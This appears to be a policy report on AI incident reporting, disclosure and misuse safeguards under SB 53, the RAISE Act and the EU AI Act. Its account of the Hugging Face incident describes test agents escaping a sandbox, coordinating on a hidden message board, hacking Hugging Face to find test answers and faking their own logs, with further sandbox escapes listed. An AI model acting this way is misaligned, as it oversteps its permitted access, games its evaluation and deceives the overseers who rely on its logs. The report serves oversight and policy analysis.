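Developers submit reports to California confidentially through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws. Officials may pass them to other parts of government, including federal agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security.

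The public gets an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the California Office of Emergency Services page that tracks the filings, does not yet list one. New York's office must publish its first in 2028, and Illinois has until January 2029. No state has therefore published a count of incidents, and even a count of zero would be hard to interpret. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

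These arrangements keep officials much better informed than other developers. The statutes name legislators, governors and government agencies as possible recipients, but don't set up a way to warn a competitor that uses the same vulnerable software. An anonymised summary might reach that competitor a year later. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to alert exposed companies directly. They also want governments to share more information with each other, and note that the AI Act already lets the EU exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

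### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so it could see the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. Without any human telling them to, they escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software the company let them use, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

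The company published a much fuller account five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together with press reports, it gives this sequence:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the message board. Staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
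- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It later rebuilt the service and resumed testing.
- **9–13 July:** Agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and then entered Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which had detected and contained the intrusion itself, disclosed it.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack.
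- **21 July:** OpenAI, which had notified Hugging Face, told the public.

Hugging Face was the most affected. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. They also used four accounts on other services, two of them only to read information. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Nobody was physically hurt, and OpenAI did not estimate the financial damage in either of its reports on the incident.

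OpenAI contacted the owners of affected services and the supplier of the faulty software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Once OpenAI knew its models were responsible, it made the incident public within about a day, faster than any of the laws would have required. The serious delay came earlier, when more than six weeks passed between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May.

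OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate independently. Their inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warnings in May. Mission Local reports that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' behaviour but has to rely on OpenAI for an account of the company's own conduct.

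### Was it reportable?

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US states: access to weights | Outside | No death or injury |
| US states: harm from a catastrophic risk | Outside | The conduct fits, but the harm was far too small |
| US states: loss of control | Outside | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| US states: deception | Arguable | There was deception, but the increase in catastrophic risk is open to dispute |
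| EU Code: cybersecurity breach | Probably reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the internal model | It was a serious breach, but the main model was never meant for release |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Outside | A hacking test is not a high-risk use |

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped their developer's control. The statutes list both kinds of conduct under catastrophic risk, but the incident did not qualify because it did not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

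When Arnold and Llerena examined the deception category in July, they thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques but could not tell from the public record whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The outside investigation later found, according to Mission Local, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger.

The evaluation exception probably does not apply either. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox. KQED describes the exception more broadly, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running.

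It is harder to say whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt it, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and this incident was far from causing mass casualties. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Having said this publicly, OpenAI would have some difficulty telling a regulator that the risk had not materially increased.

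Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings 16 days later. The office's conclusion was reasonable given what was public in July, but it is less secure now. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the matter would be settled in OpenAI's favour if the models involved did not exceed that figure. Neither of OpenAI's accounts says how many operations were used to train them.

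In Europe, OpenAI's duty to report depends on which model was responsible. An internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI never planned to release it. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, and its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI, which has signed the Code, probably had to report Sol's part within five days. California's law is better in this one respect, because its reporting duty covers a frontier model whether or not the developer has released it.

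The underlying fault in the American definition is that a developer must understand an incident before knowing whether to report it. Nobody could say in July whether the agents had been deceptive, because finding out took weeks of investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if they caused no harm. Regulators could adjust the list as they learned which events were worth knowing about.

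Such a rule would have made May's unauthorised internet access reportable before the attack on Hugging Face. A report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's own leaders had missed the significance of the same facts. But writing one would have required somebody to pass the news up the company and explain it.

### Other escapes

Several similar events became public in 2026, nearly all because a company chose to disclose them. The day before its statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the instruction by finding a way to the wider internet. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed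 that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

Voluntary disclosure has already proved incomplete. By early September, Reuters had connected OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had announced no such failures. They may have better sandboxes, or may have had escapes that they missed or kept private. Without a duty to report, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

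OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI's change of position is welcome, but it also serves the company's interests, because OpenAI would look less unusual if the law made its competitors disclose their own escapes.

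### When the test causes the harm

Governments want developers to test for dangerous abilities, and a realistic test requires a model with few safeguards. One such test harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, asked what risks such tests carry if there is no other way to set them up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, made the same mistake that month when its own test led to 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

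OpenAI's findings suggest that much of the risk was avoidable. One cause was that 198 of the test's 898 problems were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a problem that seemed impossible, the more likely some were to try something outside the rules. Many already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring system required more.

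Another cause was that OpenAI had left off safeguards that would not have interfered with the measurement. Testers have to remove filters to measure a model's full ability, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts an engineer does not limit what the test can measure. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on this test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had studied the attack by then and knew what to look for.

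OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' use, but it doesn't help testers much because they have to study the model without those protections.

The company has responded with several changes:

- It runs untrusted code in more isolated sandboxes and has added barriers between risky work and the internet.
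- It requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.
- It has set clearer rules on who can halt a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

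The 30-minute rule addresses the decision on 27 June most directly, because staff must now justify continuing a test rather than stopping it. But these are one company's internal rules, which it can change, and SB 53 sets no standard for test environments. Lawmakers who require more testing should also require containment and monitoring, or such accidents could increase with the number of tests.

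### Do reports invite lawsuits?

A detailed incident report could greatly help someone suing the company that wrote it, because it would record what the developer's model did, when staff first noticed and what they decided. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded internal records. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

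A compulsory rule removes some of that disadvantage because it applies to open and secretive companies alike, but reporting still exposes them to legal action. The states' exemptions from public-records laws keep reports away from journalists and competitors, but the reporting provisions do not stop an attorney general or a court from using a report as evidence. In Illinois, every report goes straight to the attorney general, who also enforces the act.

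The penalties for not reporting may be too small to overcome this fear. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A company that expected a $50 million lawsuit could save money by hiding the incident, even if it thought it would probably be caught. Developers can also avoid the duty to report by not looking for incidents. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its tests may never have anything to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that require a company to report its risk assessments but don't require it to make any, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

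Cybersecurity law offers a partial model. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal personal data, and European data protection law imposes a similar duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission takes the same approach to AI and says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, the protection is limited, because a claimant could still rely on the facts in the report.

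Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports, and would allow more time for incidents that need no emergency response. A regulator could use such reports to learn how often agents reach the internet during tests, without knowing which company each case came from. This suits near misses, where the pattern matters more than the company's name, but the victim of an attack in progress needs to know whose agents are in its systems and whom to call. Anonymity is also hard to preserve with so few frontier developers. A reader who knew that a case involved a hacking test and a platform for sharing models could easily guess the company.

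A better compromise would protect the report but leave the company responsible for the incident. No one could use a timely, honest report in court to prove fault, but a victim could still prove it with logs, emails and testimony. A company that reported late or left out important facts would lose the protection. Complete immunity would go too far, because liability for damage is one of the few financial reasons developers have to build stronger sandboxes. Hugging Face did not consent to OpenAI's test, and it should not lose its claim for costs because OpenAI reported the incident.

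## When does openness weaken security?

OpenAI's account of how its agents escaped a sandbox helps other developers check their own sandboxes, but it also gives attackers some idea of where such systems are weak. If a report discloses that a filter misses requests in a rare language, a regulator can press for a repair, but an attacker can start using that language the same day. How much openness weakens security depends on what the developer or agency reveals.

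| Information | Use to regulators and researchers | Use to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| A working jailbreak | Specialists can confirm the weakness | High, because they can copy it |
| Subjects or languages that a filter misses | They can press for a repair | High until the repair |
| Organisations with early access to a dangerous model | They can judge whether the choice was fair | Moderate, because thieves learn whom to target |
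| A released model's score on a hacking test | They can check the developer's claims | Low, because attackers can try the model themselves |
| Who reviews a model, and under what law | They can judge whether the review is lawful | Almost none |

A developer can often admit a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, said in November 2026 that the company's misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models, but he did not list the requests that get past them.

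### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

Companies and governments also keep secrets for reasons that have little to do with attackers. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as an efficient way to train a model. Developers have a fair claim to withhold such information from the public, but a much weaker claim to withhold it from a regulator bound to confidentiality.

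The two reasons can overlap. When Anthropic redacted evidence about automated research from METR's October assessment, it said the information could speed up other developers. That would reduce Anthropic's lead, and it might also accelerate a dangerous race. Readers can't tell which concern mattered more.

Secrecy meant to avoid embarrassment is harder to detect, because a weak safeguard both endangers the public and embarrasses the company. In government, Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The security case for hiding a flaw usually weakens once the developer has repaired it, so a company that still won't describe the flaw a year later is probably protecting something other than security.

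### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among them. At the time, there was concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so a dispute over responsibilities may have contributed to the pause. The White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

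The pause ended a useful check on American developers. In late 2024 the centre, under its earlier name, and its British counterpart had published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Readers could compare the results with what the companies said about the same models.

The centre continued to publish on Chinese models, so an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November was too broad in saying that it "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published its findings. NIST also lists an item on the next version, which came out in August. It is unclear whether the pause ever covered Chinese models.

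One of these reports casts doubt on the security argument for the pause. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) disclosed that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a new model from China's Moonshot AI, had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot was due to release the model's weights within four days. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report gives the American results only as a group, so readers can't tell which American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

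If such results were too dangerous to publish, the report on Kimi K3 would have been the most dangerous, because anyone would soon be able to run the model without its developer monitoring its use. Attackers would also learn little from a government score for an American model when developers publish their own scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A CAISI report would mainly have helped customers judge whether to believe those scores.

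A better argument for discretion is that American developers let the centre test models with their safeguards turned off, and some might refuse if the results became public. Officials could reasonably promise confidentiality in return for access, but they should describe this as a bargain with companies. The centre could still publish an overall finding on each model after release and withhold the details of the tests.

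Members of both parties objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (reproduced in Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

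Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify blocking the reports. Khanna (2026) also cites press reports that the centre had dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan directed it to study both and publish "as appropriate". Security cannot explain that omission, because findings about propaganda would not help anyone break into a computer.

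By November the centre had still not resumed its reports on American models, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it. The centre's partners can publish some work. In October, for example, its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other people may be able to run such a test, but they would not learn from it what the government has found.

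### The unpublished testing framework

It makes sense for the hacking benchmark in Executive Order 14409 to be classified. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. The tasks might also contain unpatched software flaws.

The order does not classify the framework for cooperation between the government and developers, but in August officials declined to publish it. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access to models.

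The official gave no security reason. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) could not establish whether the administration was worried about national security or simply did not want advice from outside experts. She quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

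Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, because an official had suggested it was and the government had disclosed it to private companies. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) said that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

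On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower version of the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. The government listed the records and its reasons, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

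- **The framework itself**, seven pages dated 31 July: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice.
- **A seven-page draft of an executive order from May**, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority: the privacy of internal advice.
- **28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners**: national security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality, because the names came from the companies' customer lists.

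These reasons are not equally convincing. Hiding the partners' names has a plausible security purpose, since a thief could look for the partner with the weakest defences. That risk would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing partners. The government did not claim any danger to security in the case of the draft order.

The claim about the framework is the hardest to assess. The national security exemption covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later. But the government also claimed that it could not release any part of the 60 pages separately, which is difficult to believe because the document was supposed to include rules on intellectual property and nondisclosure. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November,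 and American judges usually defer to the government on what endangers national security.

Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike or give favoured companies' customers access first. A small developer cannot tell whether its next model would qualify for review, while the three companies that saw the draft had time to prepare. Protect Democracy adds that California's legislators have to set AI standards without knowing what the federal government already asks of developers.

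In August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, questioned the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, they wanted a public framework based on a statute and asked for a reply within 30 days. They also warned that customers who fear losing access to American models through a "black-box" process may turn to Chinese ones (quoted in CyberScoop). If they are right, some of this secrecy harms American security. The government could give customers much of the predictability they need by publishing the procedure, even if it kept the benchmark classified.

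### Who decides what to withhold?

Laws on frontier models try to settle the conflict by giving regulators and the public different information. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all let the developer prepare the public version, but they differ in what the regulator receives.

| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for removing material from public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or another law | Protecting safeguards, or sensitive commercial information |
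| Must the developer explain what it removed? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The Code does not require it |
| Does the regulator get the full document? | Not automatically | Yes, except where national security law forbids it |
| Who can check the removals? | Nobody does so routinely | The AI Office, by comparing the two versions |

The American duty to explain redactions lets readers see that something is missing and why, but the developer alone decides whether its reason is good enough. California requires the developer to keep the original text for five years, so the attorney general should be able to obtain it in an investigation. But someone would first have to suspect the company based on a document from which it may have removed the evidence. Illinois will have a somewhat better check from 2028, when auditors will be entitled to see unredacted versions.

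In Europe, the AI Office can check a public summary against the full report to see whether it is misleading. But the Office may be the full report's only outside reader, and a busy official can miss a mistake that many researchers reading it would have found. The public can request documents from the European Commission under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission may withhold them to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

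The states' public-records exemptions for incident reports and internal-use summaries encourage candid reporting and keep sensitive details away from attackers. They also protect information that is merely embarrassing, because they cover the whole report, including any harmless parts.

The White House has had to explain its reasons for withholding records in more detail than developers have to explain their redactions. Protect Democracy's lawsuit led the government to list 30 records with a reason for each, and a judge can test those reasons. SB 53 gives the public no similar way to challenge a company's redactions. The best arrangement would combine the European and American rules, so that the regulator receives the full document, the public receives an explanation of each redaction, and the regulator can order the developer to restore text removed without good reason.

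### What computer security has learned

Software engineers have faced this conflict for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program can publish it, which alerts both users and attackers, or tell only the developer, which may do nothing. Many researchers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer privately and publish the flaw once a fix is available or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days.

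Publicity speeds up repairs. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosing a flaw made the manufacturer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Secrecy without a time limit removes the pressure that disclosure creates. SB 53 has this defect because it does not require developers to restore redacted text after fixing the problem. The pause in CAISI's reports has the same defect because the officials who ordered it announced no end date.

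Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but that this may not be true of AI research. Whether openness about AI strengthens or weakens security depends largely on whether defenders can act on what they learn.

A programmer can often repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A jailbreak is usually one example of a wider weakness, so a developer that blocks it may leave close variants working. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update a filter for every customer at once, whereas software companies have to wait for customers to install a repair. A short deadline may therefore be realistic for a hosted model, but it is less useful for an open-weight model because the developer cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

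A dangerous ability differs from both kinds of flaw. If a model can help design a pathogen, the remedy may be better vaccines or stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could take years. Under a 90-day deadline, the danger would become public long before anyone could defend against it. Hacking ability is somewhere in between. Trusted partners with early access to a model can repair their systems before its release. But models that quickly turn a published flaw into a working attack leave less time for repairs, so the usual deadlines for software may need to change.

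Secrecy also protects less when others can easily make the same discovery. AISI can already find jailbreaks automatically, so developers should not assume that an unpublished weakness will stay hidden.

Lawmakers could adapt coordinated disclosure to these differences. A developer that found a serious weakness would promptly tell the regulator and any competitor likely to have the same weakness, and would tell the public how severe it was. It would publish the technical details after the repair or by a set date, unless the regulator agreed in writing to an extension. In biology, where a weakness may never be repaired, the regulator could renew the extension for as long as necessary, but would have to give its reasons each time.

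## When does preventing misuse cost privacy, useful work or open models?

To prevent misuse, a developer monitors its users, refuses some requests and keeps its model's weights private. These precautions also affect people who mean no harm. The developer may store and read their conversations, its filters may reject their research questions, and they cannot run or study the model on their own computers.

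### The arithmetic of scanning

A developer can't respond to misuse it doesn't see, so it scans messages for signs of danger, and its staff read some of the conversations that the software flags. But dangerous messages are so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose people send a chatbot a billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

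- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alarms
- 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms

Only about one in 1,050 flagged messages is dangerous, and the filter still misses 50 dangerous messages. If each flag took two minutes to review, the developer would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. They would spend nearly all that time reading messages from people who had done nothing wrong.

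The developer could run the flagged messages through a second filter of the same accuracy. If the two filters made unrelated mistakes, about 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, few enough for a small team to review. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both could wrongly flag dialogue from a crime novel or a nurse's question about fatal doses.

A single message is often ambiguous, but a month of messages from the same account may reveal a plan. The developer can only review those messages if it has kept them.

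When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring business customers to let it keep data from its strongest models for 30 days. Some of these customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which the company analysed their messages and then discarded them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company made the change because checking each exchange separately is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, which can extend over many sessions and accounts. People with personal accounts were not affected, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

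Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 of them, Anthropic designed a compromise in which the records stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. The customer has to pay for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must also find staff to deal with the alerts.

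This arrangement should work well for a bank when an employee's password is stolen, since the bank wants to know. It would do much less against a customer planning an attack, because the warning would go to the attacker. Its safety therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses eligible customers. Until the system reaches them, those customers can use the models with no retention, so Anthropic has temporarily given up records it considers necessary for detection. Ordinary users don't have this option, although their conversations may be more intimate than a bank's.

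### When should a company call the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier without telling the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had considered referring it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting the Canadian police.

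OpenAI told the minister that it had since made its criteria more flexible, so it might now judge a user to be an imminent risk even if they hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also disclosed that the shooter had a second account, which it discovered only after her name became public. The ban had therefore neither kept her off ChatGPT nor alerted anyone who could have intervened.

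The Canadian government was not satisfied with OpenAI's commitments. Solomon said they lacked "a detailed plan", according to Global News, and The Logic reports that he asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new procedures. OpenAI also faces several lawsuits over the shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

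The case for a duty to report is that a company may be the only one to see a warning, and its staff should not have to decide alone whether to act on it. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats and would create an independent body of experts to judge difficult cases. The article concedes that the duty might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly credible and imminent.

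Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a low threshold for alerting the police would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could lead police to investigate innocent people. The same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to almost everything people write. He thinks the public should judge OpenAI by whether its process was sound and whether it followed that process. For this, companies would have to publish their standards for alerting the police and report each year how often they do so.

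Canada's federal privacy law lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also allows the use of personal data to protect a life, but it requires companies to have a legal basis for scanning messages, collect only the data they need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Neither law contains a general duty to warn the police. A company might therefore break privacy law by reporting too freely but not by staying silent, though silence may still expose it to lawsuits like those against OpenAI. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, adds that restricting access to chatbots would still not tell companies what to do when they detect alarming behaviour.

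Hindsight makes the right threshold look more obvious than it was. Nobody can tell how many people OpenAI would have reported to the police under a lower threshold without knowing how many similar accounts it had banned with no violence afterwards. A duty to report could also backfire if it applied only to threats that a company finds, since the company could avoid it by searching less. Under US law, online companies similarly must report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it but do not have to look for it. Many look anyway, partly because software can check images against a database of known material, but no such database exists for threats.

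Geist's proposal for published standards and annual figures is the best place to start, though the figures would be more useful if they included how many referrals the police considered justified. The proposal would still leave the hardest decisions to company staff. An expert panel could improve those decisions, but it would let more strangers read private conversations, so companies should first remove names and other identifying details.

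Canada plans to make one regulator responsible for both online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is still trying to obtain documents about the Tumbler Ridge case. In October, OpenAI asked a court to review the commissioner's order to produce them, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

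### Blocking defenders and scientists

Filters struggle to tell defenders from attackers, so when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it chose who could use the model. It gave vetted organisations access for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The strongest argument for this restriction is that it gives defenders a head start. The partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when such companies repair their products, they protect many people who will never use the model. But a small water company or a foreign hospital outside the programme can't search its own systems with the best tool available, and it may have older software that no large company will repair. The restriction also favours companies that are already powerful. In September, Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic's *Made with Fable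 5.1* mentions plans to include more domestic and international partners.

Anthropic relied on filters for Fable 5, the public version of the June model. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and the company could not easily separate that help from help with medical research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, for example, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

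Anthropic could instead have withheld Fable 5 from everyone until its filters improved, which it estimated would take weeks or months. Releasing the model with broad filters let programmers and lawyers use it in the meantime, though biologists were hindered the most. In August, the company retrained the biology filter and reported that the new version sent about 85 percent fewer requests to the weaker model. Patients and students benefited most. The filter still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

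For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60 percent fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them. Interventions would fall to zero if a filter blocked nothing, so the figures for both fields show that users meet fewer obstacles but not how many dangerous requests now get through.

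Anthropic also limited requests for help in developing advanced AI models, at first without telling the users affected. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After complaints, it apologised and made the limits visible. Hidden limits may slow an attacker, who can't tell what to work around, but they are especially harmful to researchers, who may conclude from a deliberately weakened answer that the model lacks an ability or that an idea doesn't work.

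The main compromise is to verify users and loosen the safeguards for their own field, while keeping the others in place. Anthropic has one such programme for security professionals and another, developed with the US government, for life scientists. This is better than one setting for everyone, because a vaccine laboratory can prove facts about itself that no filter could infer from a message. But it favours established institutions, since an independent researcher who finds security flaws in her spare time, or a scientist at a poor university abroad, may do equally valuable work and find it harder to qualify.

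### The June export directive

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June shut out far more people than any of these safeguards. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company disabled both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

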